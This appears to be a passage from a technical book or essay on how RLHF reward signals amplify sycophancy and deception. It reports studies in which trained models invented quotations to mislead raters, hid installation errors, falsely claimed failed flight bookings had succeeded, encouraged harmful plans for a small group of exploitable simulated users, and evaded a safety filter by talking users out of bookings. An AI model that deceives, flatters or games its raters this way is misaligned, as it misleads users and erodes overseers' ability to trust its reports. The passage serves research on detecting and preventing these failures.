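Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem about when optimisation increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. If β keeps its earlier meaning as that weight, the theorem is

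agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance over answers drawn from the reference model, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers, is always positive. Agreement with false beliefs therefore rises exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β).

Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the earlier example with a thumbs weight of 0.6, m₁ is 3.32, m₀ is 2.23 and Z is 2.55. Agreement therefore rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (3.32 − 2.23) / 2.55 = 0.09, from 30% to 39%.

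The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model almost always agrees or almost always disagrees, so the rewards change its behavior less. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise agreement to about 1.5%.

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The agreeing answers average only 0.5, so a developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce agreement. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, training with β = 10 lowers agreement slightly, to 29%. Training with β = 1 raises it to 71%, because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing answers that score 5.

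With best-of-n, the change in agreement follows a similar rule and equals n × Cov(A, u^(n−1)), where u is an answer's position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

The theorem takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the raters by assuming unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The average reward for agreeing answers then exceeds the average reward for corrections by the average of ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers a given agreeing answer to a given correction.

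This average and a simple count of votes can favor different kinds of answer. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average of the log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model gives agreeing answers a slightly lower average score than corrections.

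Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Data from Bhattacharjee and colleagues only partly support the conjecture. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for validating mistaken moral claims was 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Across all kinds of claims, however, the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

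### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁/m₀)).

In the example with a thumbs weight of 0.6, λ is 0.5 × ln(3.32/2.23), or 0.2. Agreeing and correcting then earn the same reward, and agreement returns to 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty therefore interferes as little as possible with what else the policy learned.

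It does nothing about the original 30%, though. A developer also needs a detector that can recognise both a user's false belief and an answer that endorses it, perhaps only by omission. The policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as it can with any other grader. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

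Their experiments tested the theory's prediction of whether sycophancy will increase or decrease. They took questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they told a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

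The researchers then used best-of-n on new answers from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and less common on the others, as predicted. The different model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO than before.

Part of the measured preference may be for style. The agreeing answers were written under instructions to support the user, so they may have sounded more encouraging, and the researchers did not correct for length or tone. The best-of-n result is more persuasive because the measured preference also predicted what happened to answers written without those instructions. Still, the reward models favoured correction on most questions, so a developer can't assume that optimisation will always increase sycophancy.

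Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or other models, which would not inherit raters' biases. But with such feedback, how often a model wrongly agrees with users can still depend on the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using another model as grader, with instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For all 20 values they selected, the trained model wrongly agreed with users more often than when the instructions emphasised the opposite value. The average difference was only about three percentage points, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it.

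### People trusted the flattering model more

A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery might be getting what they want. Whether this is a failure depends on how the flattery affects them and other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied these effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), using 11 language models and three experiments with 2,405 participants.

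They looked at approval of what users had done, which is harder to check than agreement with a factual claim. On average, the 11 models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. Reddit users replied that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

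In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that either affirmed their actions or did not. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for only some participants.

The participants who got sycophantic answers were 43% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right in the imagined conflicts, and 25% more convinced in the real ones. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The Decoder reports that 75% of participants who got non-sycophantic answers apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones. The sycophantic answers rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

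Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were 13% more willing to use the model again and trusted it more, and they often described it as objective or fair. Neither a more neutral tone nor telling them that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgement.

The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison was with answers that sided with the human consensus against the participant, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, the chatbot lowered participants' willingness to make amends by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some of these participants may have had nothing to apologise for.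 All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments measured the effect of one interaction.

The ratings are the more worrying result for training a reward model. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so the study does not show which kind they would have chosen side by side. But if ChatGPT users give a thumbs up in the same way that participants gave ratings, OpenAI's reward would have favoured the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

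### Would long-term satisfaction be a better reward?

OpenAI's remedy relies on users preferring good advice once they have had time to see its results, which is plausible for some advice. Someone who quits a job because a chatbot praised a hopeless business plan will probably regret it within a year. A later rating could reflect that regret, unlike a thumbs-up given seconds after the answer.

Later ratings will favour an honest correction over flattery only if enough users find out that the flattering advice was bad. Suppose users first rate a flattering answer 1 and an honest correction 0.5. A fraction q of them later learn the truth, and they lower their rating of the flattery to 0 and raise their rating of the correction to 1. The rest don't change their ratings. The average later rating is then 1 − q for flattery and 0.5 + 0.5q for the correction. If a fifth of users learn the truth,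 flattery still has the higher average, 0.8 compared with 0.6. The correction has the higher average only if more than a third of users learn the truth.

That fraction could be small for personal advice. Somebody who never apologises to a friend doesn't see how the friendship would have gone if they had, and Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook flattery for objectivity. The friend also doesn't get to rate the advice. A reward based on the user's satisfaction, over any period, leaves out harm to other people unless that harm eventually makes the user unhappy too.

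How a developer measures satisfaction also matters. Continued use is easy to count, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a paper on delusions associated with AI, describes a study by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue for longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The paper reports this only as a correlation, and people with stronger delusions may talk for longer anyway. Still, a developer who used the length of conversations as a sign of satisfaction would be rewarding chatbots for endorsing delusions. Asking people months later whether the advice helped would be better, but there would be few answers, and it would be hard to know which of hundreds of replies had helped.

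Long-term satisfaction is probably a better reward than immediate thumbs ratings for advice whose results users can see. It would still be an imperfect measure of good advice, for much the same reasons that Hibbard's long-term happiness was an incomplete target. None of the studies by Sharma, Shapira, Cheng, Bhattacharjee and their colleagues trained a policy on it, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI also promised to let testers' judgement block a launch, which doesn't rely on users noticing the problem.

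### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy hasn't disappeared since 2025. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no statistically significant trend since 2024. But in the same study, even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic than any of these models did not polarise participants' choices.

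Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, and counted only that kind of agreement. The rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. On average, the models agreed inappropriately in response to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

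The two studies are compatible, because a model can usually lean towards the user's side and still correct plainly false claims. Results also depend on what researchers compare, since a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore pairs each test with a control that differs only in the user's line.

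Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether information about the user makes sycophancy worse, as OpenAI had suspected it did in some cases. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was not just the extra text. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could leave the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

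## Experiments in which models learned to mislead their raters

People can judge flattery by reading it, but a rater with three minutes to check a claim about a long document will find it hard to tell a wrong answer with a good argument from a right one. If raters approve both, training rewards whatever makes an answer look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

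The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY collection by picking one of two options and writing an argument for it. In the second, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

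The researchers used PPO to train two policies on the questions and one on the programs. One of the question-answering policies used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This was meant to imitate human raters, who in a pilot study had relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program.

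The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers, giving them the full passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table compares their judgements of outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
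|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Lower effort doesn't explain the raters' mistakes, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The decline was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the policy, making more mistakes after training.

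Before training, the model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or quoted irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments stuck to one option and supported it with invented quotations and statistics, passages taken out of context, or faulty causal reasoning that was harder to spot. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, and their structure was harder to follow, so raters relied on running a few simple tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the tests in APPS.

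Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they also trained policies on the true reward. Accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled raters much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Could the model have learned to be right?

The most serious criticism of this experiment is in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had set out to build on the work and found problems in its code. The passages in QuALITY average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the code cut them off after roughly 480. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and for about 88% of the examples it was not. The reward models were given none of the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument.

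Under these conditions the policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then trained a policy against the general reward model again, this time giving both networks the whole passage. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and they also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their repeat of the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward model's score rose, but here it did not, so the fall seems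 to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing passages.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that many developers have to shorten their inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second point is only partly convincing. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes and can search for the relevant part, while the reward model had no passage to search. The original paper also describes its training as standard practice and doesn't mention either limitation.

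The critics didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three experiments. Their rerun also doesn't show how convincing the remaining mistakes were. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at defending its wrong answers. The criticism therefore doesn't overturn the measurements of the raters. But those raters were judging a policy that had little chance to learn the truth, so the measurements are weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to question answering.

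The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two automatic tests rather than a reward model, so the result mainly shows what happens when developers optimise against a check as shallow as a hurried rater's.

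Nobody in this exchange disputes that rewarding approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead. The disagreement is about how often that incentive affects the policy in normal training, which depends largely on how much information is available to the rater or the reward model.

### When raters see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training should produce when raters judge from incomplete observations. A simple case is the robot hand in the 2017 experiments, which only appeared to grasp its object. A more current case is when an assistant runs commands on a computer and its user sees only a log.

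Lang and colleagues assume that a rater who sees a log considers what might have happened, gives each possibility a probability, and averages the values of those possibilities. Call the result the apparent value:

apparent value = average true value of what the rater thinks may have happened.

If raters choose between logs by apparent value, the fitted scores will match apparent values. The best policy for those scores is then the one with the highest average apparent value, which may not be the one with the highest average true value.

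In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install some software. It can skip the job, install the software normally, or install it with a command that discards all error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discards error messages. If the installation fails and the assistant has discarded them, the log is empty, just as it is when the assistant skips the job.

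The following numbers are invented. Success is worth 6, and skipping the job is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so an empty log appears to be worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

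| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show errors | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−3) = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−5) = 0.5 | ½ × 6 + ½ × (−1) = 2.5 |

The user is best off with visible errors, but training will favour hiding them as long as the rater thinks a hidden failure is less than 60% likely. At 60%, an empty log looks as bad to the rater as an error message. A rater who knew exactly what the policy did would know that every empty log meant a hidden failure, and the apparent value of hiding errors would drop to its true value of 0.5. Raters seldom know the policy that well, especially while training is still changing it.

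Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when raters are too suspicious. For example, suppose another installation always succeeds and normally leaves an empty log. Success is worth 4, but only 3 if the assistant prints a long report that the user has to read. If the rater thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped job, a success without the report appears to be worth only 2. The policy then learns to print the report, which leaves the user worse off.

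In this example, no level of trust from the rater makes the quiet installation score higher than both printing the report and skipping the job. Once the rater thinks an empty log is more than 75% likely to mean success, an empty log scores higher than the report. But skipping the job also leaves an empty log, so it scores the same as the quiet installation, or higher if the installation sometimes fails with a visible error. When the researchers trained policies on a version of this example, the policy trained with a trusting simulated rater skipped the job, and the one trained with a suspicious rater printed the report.

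The general theorem says that these are the only two ways to go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. For any policy,

average apparent value − average true value = E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that is best for approval is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best for approval, then the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, so either its E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), its E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both.

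"Deceptive" here describes a policy's effect on the rater's beliefs and does not require intent. The theorem describes the policy that maximizes approval, which real training may never reach. It also assumes that raters weigh the possibilities consistently, although Lang and colleagues expect less consistent raters to cause problems at least as bad.

If developers knew what raters believed when they saw each log, they could correct for those beliefs. When the researchers tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, training found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the first installation example, even an exact model of the rater isn't enough, because successful installations look identical whether or not the assistant discarded errors. Developers can infer the average value of the two kinds of installation from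 the rater's choices, but not the difference between them. Outside such small cases, developers also have no list of their raters' beliefs.

### Thumbs up from simulated users

Users of an assistant that books flights have much the same partial view, because they see its messages but not its exchanges with the booking system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a policy in this situation and in three others. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment. Those critics distinguish between feedback from users and feedback from paid raters.

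Language models played the users, writing their messages and giving a thumbs up or down. The model being trained started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. The researchers repeatedly collected its conversations with these users and trained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with single ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers.

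In the booking conversations, the booking system always returned an error, and users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted this. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as though nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage harmful plans that users wanted it to support. When users were undecided about doing something harmful, it left out the risks. When users asked about politics, it agreed with them however extreme their views were. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

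In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. So the researchers made most of the therapy users reward sensible advice and only a small group reward encouragement of their harmful plans. The model could tell the groups apart from a short description of each user's character. Even when the small group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions called these users gullible, but the model learned the same behaviour when the groups differed in other ways.

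The earlier formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy helps to explain why such a small group is enough. It sets the probabilities of answers separately for each prompt, so the best answer to one kind of user doesn't depend on how many other users there are. When a group is rare, the policy has fewer examples to learn from, but the same behaviour is rewarded. The problem is also hard to see in the average rating. If the 2% rate sensible advice 0 and encouragement 1, and everyone else rates sensible advice 1, targeting the small group raises the average only from 0.98 to 1.

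Public tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the behaviour either. After training with 2% of users open to manipulation, the policy scored no differently from the original model. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

### Safeguards with mixed results

One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried during training was to mix in examples from public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They did improve the policy's results on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

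The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a list of written principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is harder to detect, because advice to reconsider a trip is sometimes good.

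The researchers also asked a trained policy to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful advice. It usually justified the advice as being for the user's own good, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, so this doesn't establish that the policy planned to manipulate anyone.

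The experiments used simulated users, so the size of the real problem is unknown. They show that a policy can find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, if such users exist and the conversation contains clues to who they are, but not how many real people give such feedback or how clear the clues would be. Another language model wrote the short descriptions of the simulated users, while real users reveal themselves more gradually and less consistently. A real customer would also find out at the airport that there was no booking, and might then complain. The researchers call their set-up for undecided users unrealistic. They decided against an experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems of deploying such a policy.

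Paid raters are probably harder to target. A policy normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When raters write the prompts themselves, though, their messages may reveal something about them.

### Helping raters to see more

The main proposal for keeping human judgement useful on hard tasks is to have AI systems help raters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version called recursive reward modelling. Developers first train a system on a task that people can judge unaided. That system then helps people judge the outputs of a second system on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

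Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take far too long, so other systems summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and an educated person could judge the results, so developers can train these helper systems with ordinary reward models.

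The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Similarly, in mathematics, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as working it out. They argue that the assumption holds again if the system also has to explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

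The QuALITY experiment directly challenges that argument. The policy chose between two options and explained its choice, and after training, its explanations made raters' judgements worse. An explanation helps only if the rater can check its parts. Raters can easily check a quotation by searching the text, but checking a plausible account of why a character acted as he did may take as long as answering the original question.

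Dividing up the judging also allows new mistakes. If nobody checks some aspect of the novel, the policy can let that aspect get worse, or change it in any way that improves the others. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose how to divide the task and another could look for anything the first left out. They consider it an open question whether one helper's small errors grow into larger ones in the next system, or whether the process can be made to correct itself.

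A simpler form of help is a critic, a model that reads an output and points out errors to the rater. A critic can mislead too, by flagging things that are correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and that an unaided rater approves half of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. The rater makes 26 mistakes. If a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the rater rejects every flagged answer, the rater makes about 21 mistakes. But if only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, the same critic raises the number of mistakes from 14 to about 26, because most of the answers it flags are now correct. In both cases the rater approves 80% fewer wrong answers, so a developer who mainly fears misleading answers might accept the false alarms.

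Tests of assistance have had mixed results. Among the studies that Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, while Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Khan's judges couldn't read the whole passage, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Such a tool would have exposed some of the invented evidence that fooled Wen's raters. Wen and colleagues also note that most research on assistance, including work on critics that look for bugs in code, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The only exception they name is a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which looked at models that criticise their own outputs.

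Even a test on misleading errors can be too easy if the errors come from a policy that was never trained against the assisted rater. The critic in the example catches 80% of wrong answers, but training would reward the policy for producing more errors like the 20% it misses. Similarly, the booking filter would have done well on a fixed set of lies about bookings, but a policy trained against it learned to evade it.

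## ChatGPT's goblins: a reward for style that spread

From November 2025, OpenAI noticed its models mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. It eventually traced the habit to a reward for style and described the investigation in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), posted on 29 April.

After complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

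ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option was "Nerdy". It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The system prompt for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

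The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

Comparing outputs for the same task controls for differences between tasks, since some, such as writing a fantasy story, invite goblins, and some get higher scores than others whatever the output says. But an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A better test of whether the reward favoured goblins themselves would be to remove the goblin, change nothing else and score the output again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or say how large the differences in score were. Whether the reward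 favoured goblins or only the playfulness around them may not have affected what the policy learned, since training makes a word more likely even if it merely tends to appear in outputs that score well for other reasons.

OpenAI also doesn't say how it built this reward, or whether it was trained on human judgements. The grader could have been a reward model, or a language model given a written description of the personality. The case is therefore evidence about graders in general, not specifically about reward models.

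### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if goblins went from appearing in 1% of outputs with the prompt to 4%, they might have gone from 0.05% to 0.2% of outputs without it.

A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. The formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no such transfer. Williams and colleagues' policy did limit its harmful advice to a few simulated users, but the other users in that experiment rewarded good advice. OpenAI mentions no reward that discouraged goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

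The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins ended up among these examples, and a model trained on them learned the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

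OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

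GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit could outlast the personality that started it. It's less clear how much each route contributed, since OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reused outputs.

The mentions of goblins did little harm and were easy to count once somebody looked for them. A grader that slightly favours long answers or a confident tone is harder to detect, because every answer has some length and tone.

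### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can look for such preferences by changing one feature of an answer and seeing whether its score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models this way. Four were recent and near the top of the rankings, and the fifth, DeBERTa, dated from 2023.

To test for length bias, researchers gave each reward model school maths problems with one wrong and one correct answer, both about 180 words long. They then replaced the correct answer with a wordier version of about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

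| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and favoured longer answers. The newer models favour shorter ones too strongly. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. It is reasonable for a reward model to penalise padding, but not so heavily that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one.

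Hedging had a larger effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of the correct answer made the reward models pick it over a plainly stated wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it should have favoured the one that admitted doubt, but it did so in only 2.4% of cases. InstructGPT had the opposite fault and hedged even on easy questions, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the training data.

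In multiple-choice questions, DeBERTa also tended to favour the last option, and the newer models the first. The size of the effect varied a lot. For Skywork-Llama-8B, moving the correct option from first to last lowered accuracy by 24 points on maths problems but made no difference on another set of tasks. Reward models seldom score multiple-choice questions in practice, so this bias may matter less than the others.

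Finally, the researchers checked whether reward models give higher scores to the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with the answer's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, if the language models whose style scores well also write better answers.

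Formatting can have a similar effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other invents an "autumn hormone" and has bold text, several paragraphs and an exclamation mark. A public reward model scored the invented answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference predicts that the invented answer would be preferred only 50.4% of the time, but best-of-n would still pick it over the correct one.

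Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of hedging. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected representation is

h′ = h − (p·h)p,

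which leaves nothing along p for the score to depend on. The correction reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to roughly zero, and hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on other answers. It also worked well for length and partly for position. It failed for sycophancy, because reward models that gave less credit for agreeing with a mistaken user also tended to give less for agreeing with a user who was right.

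### Values that come from the pretrained network

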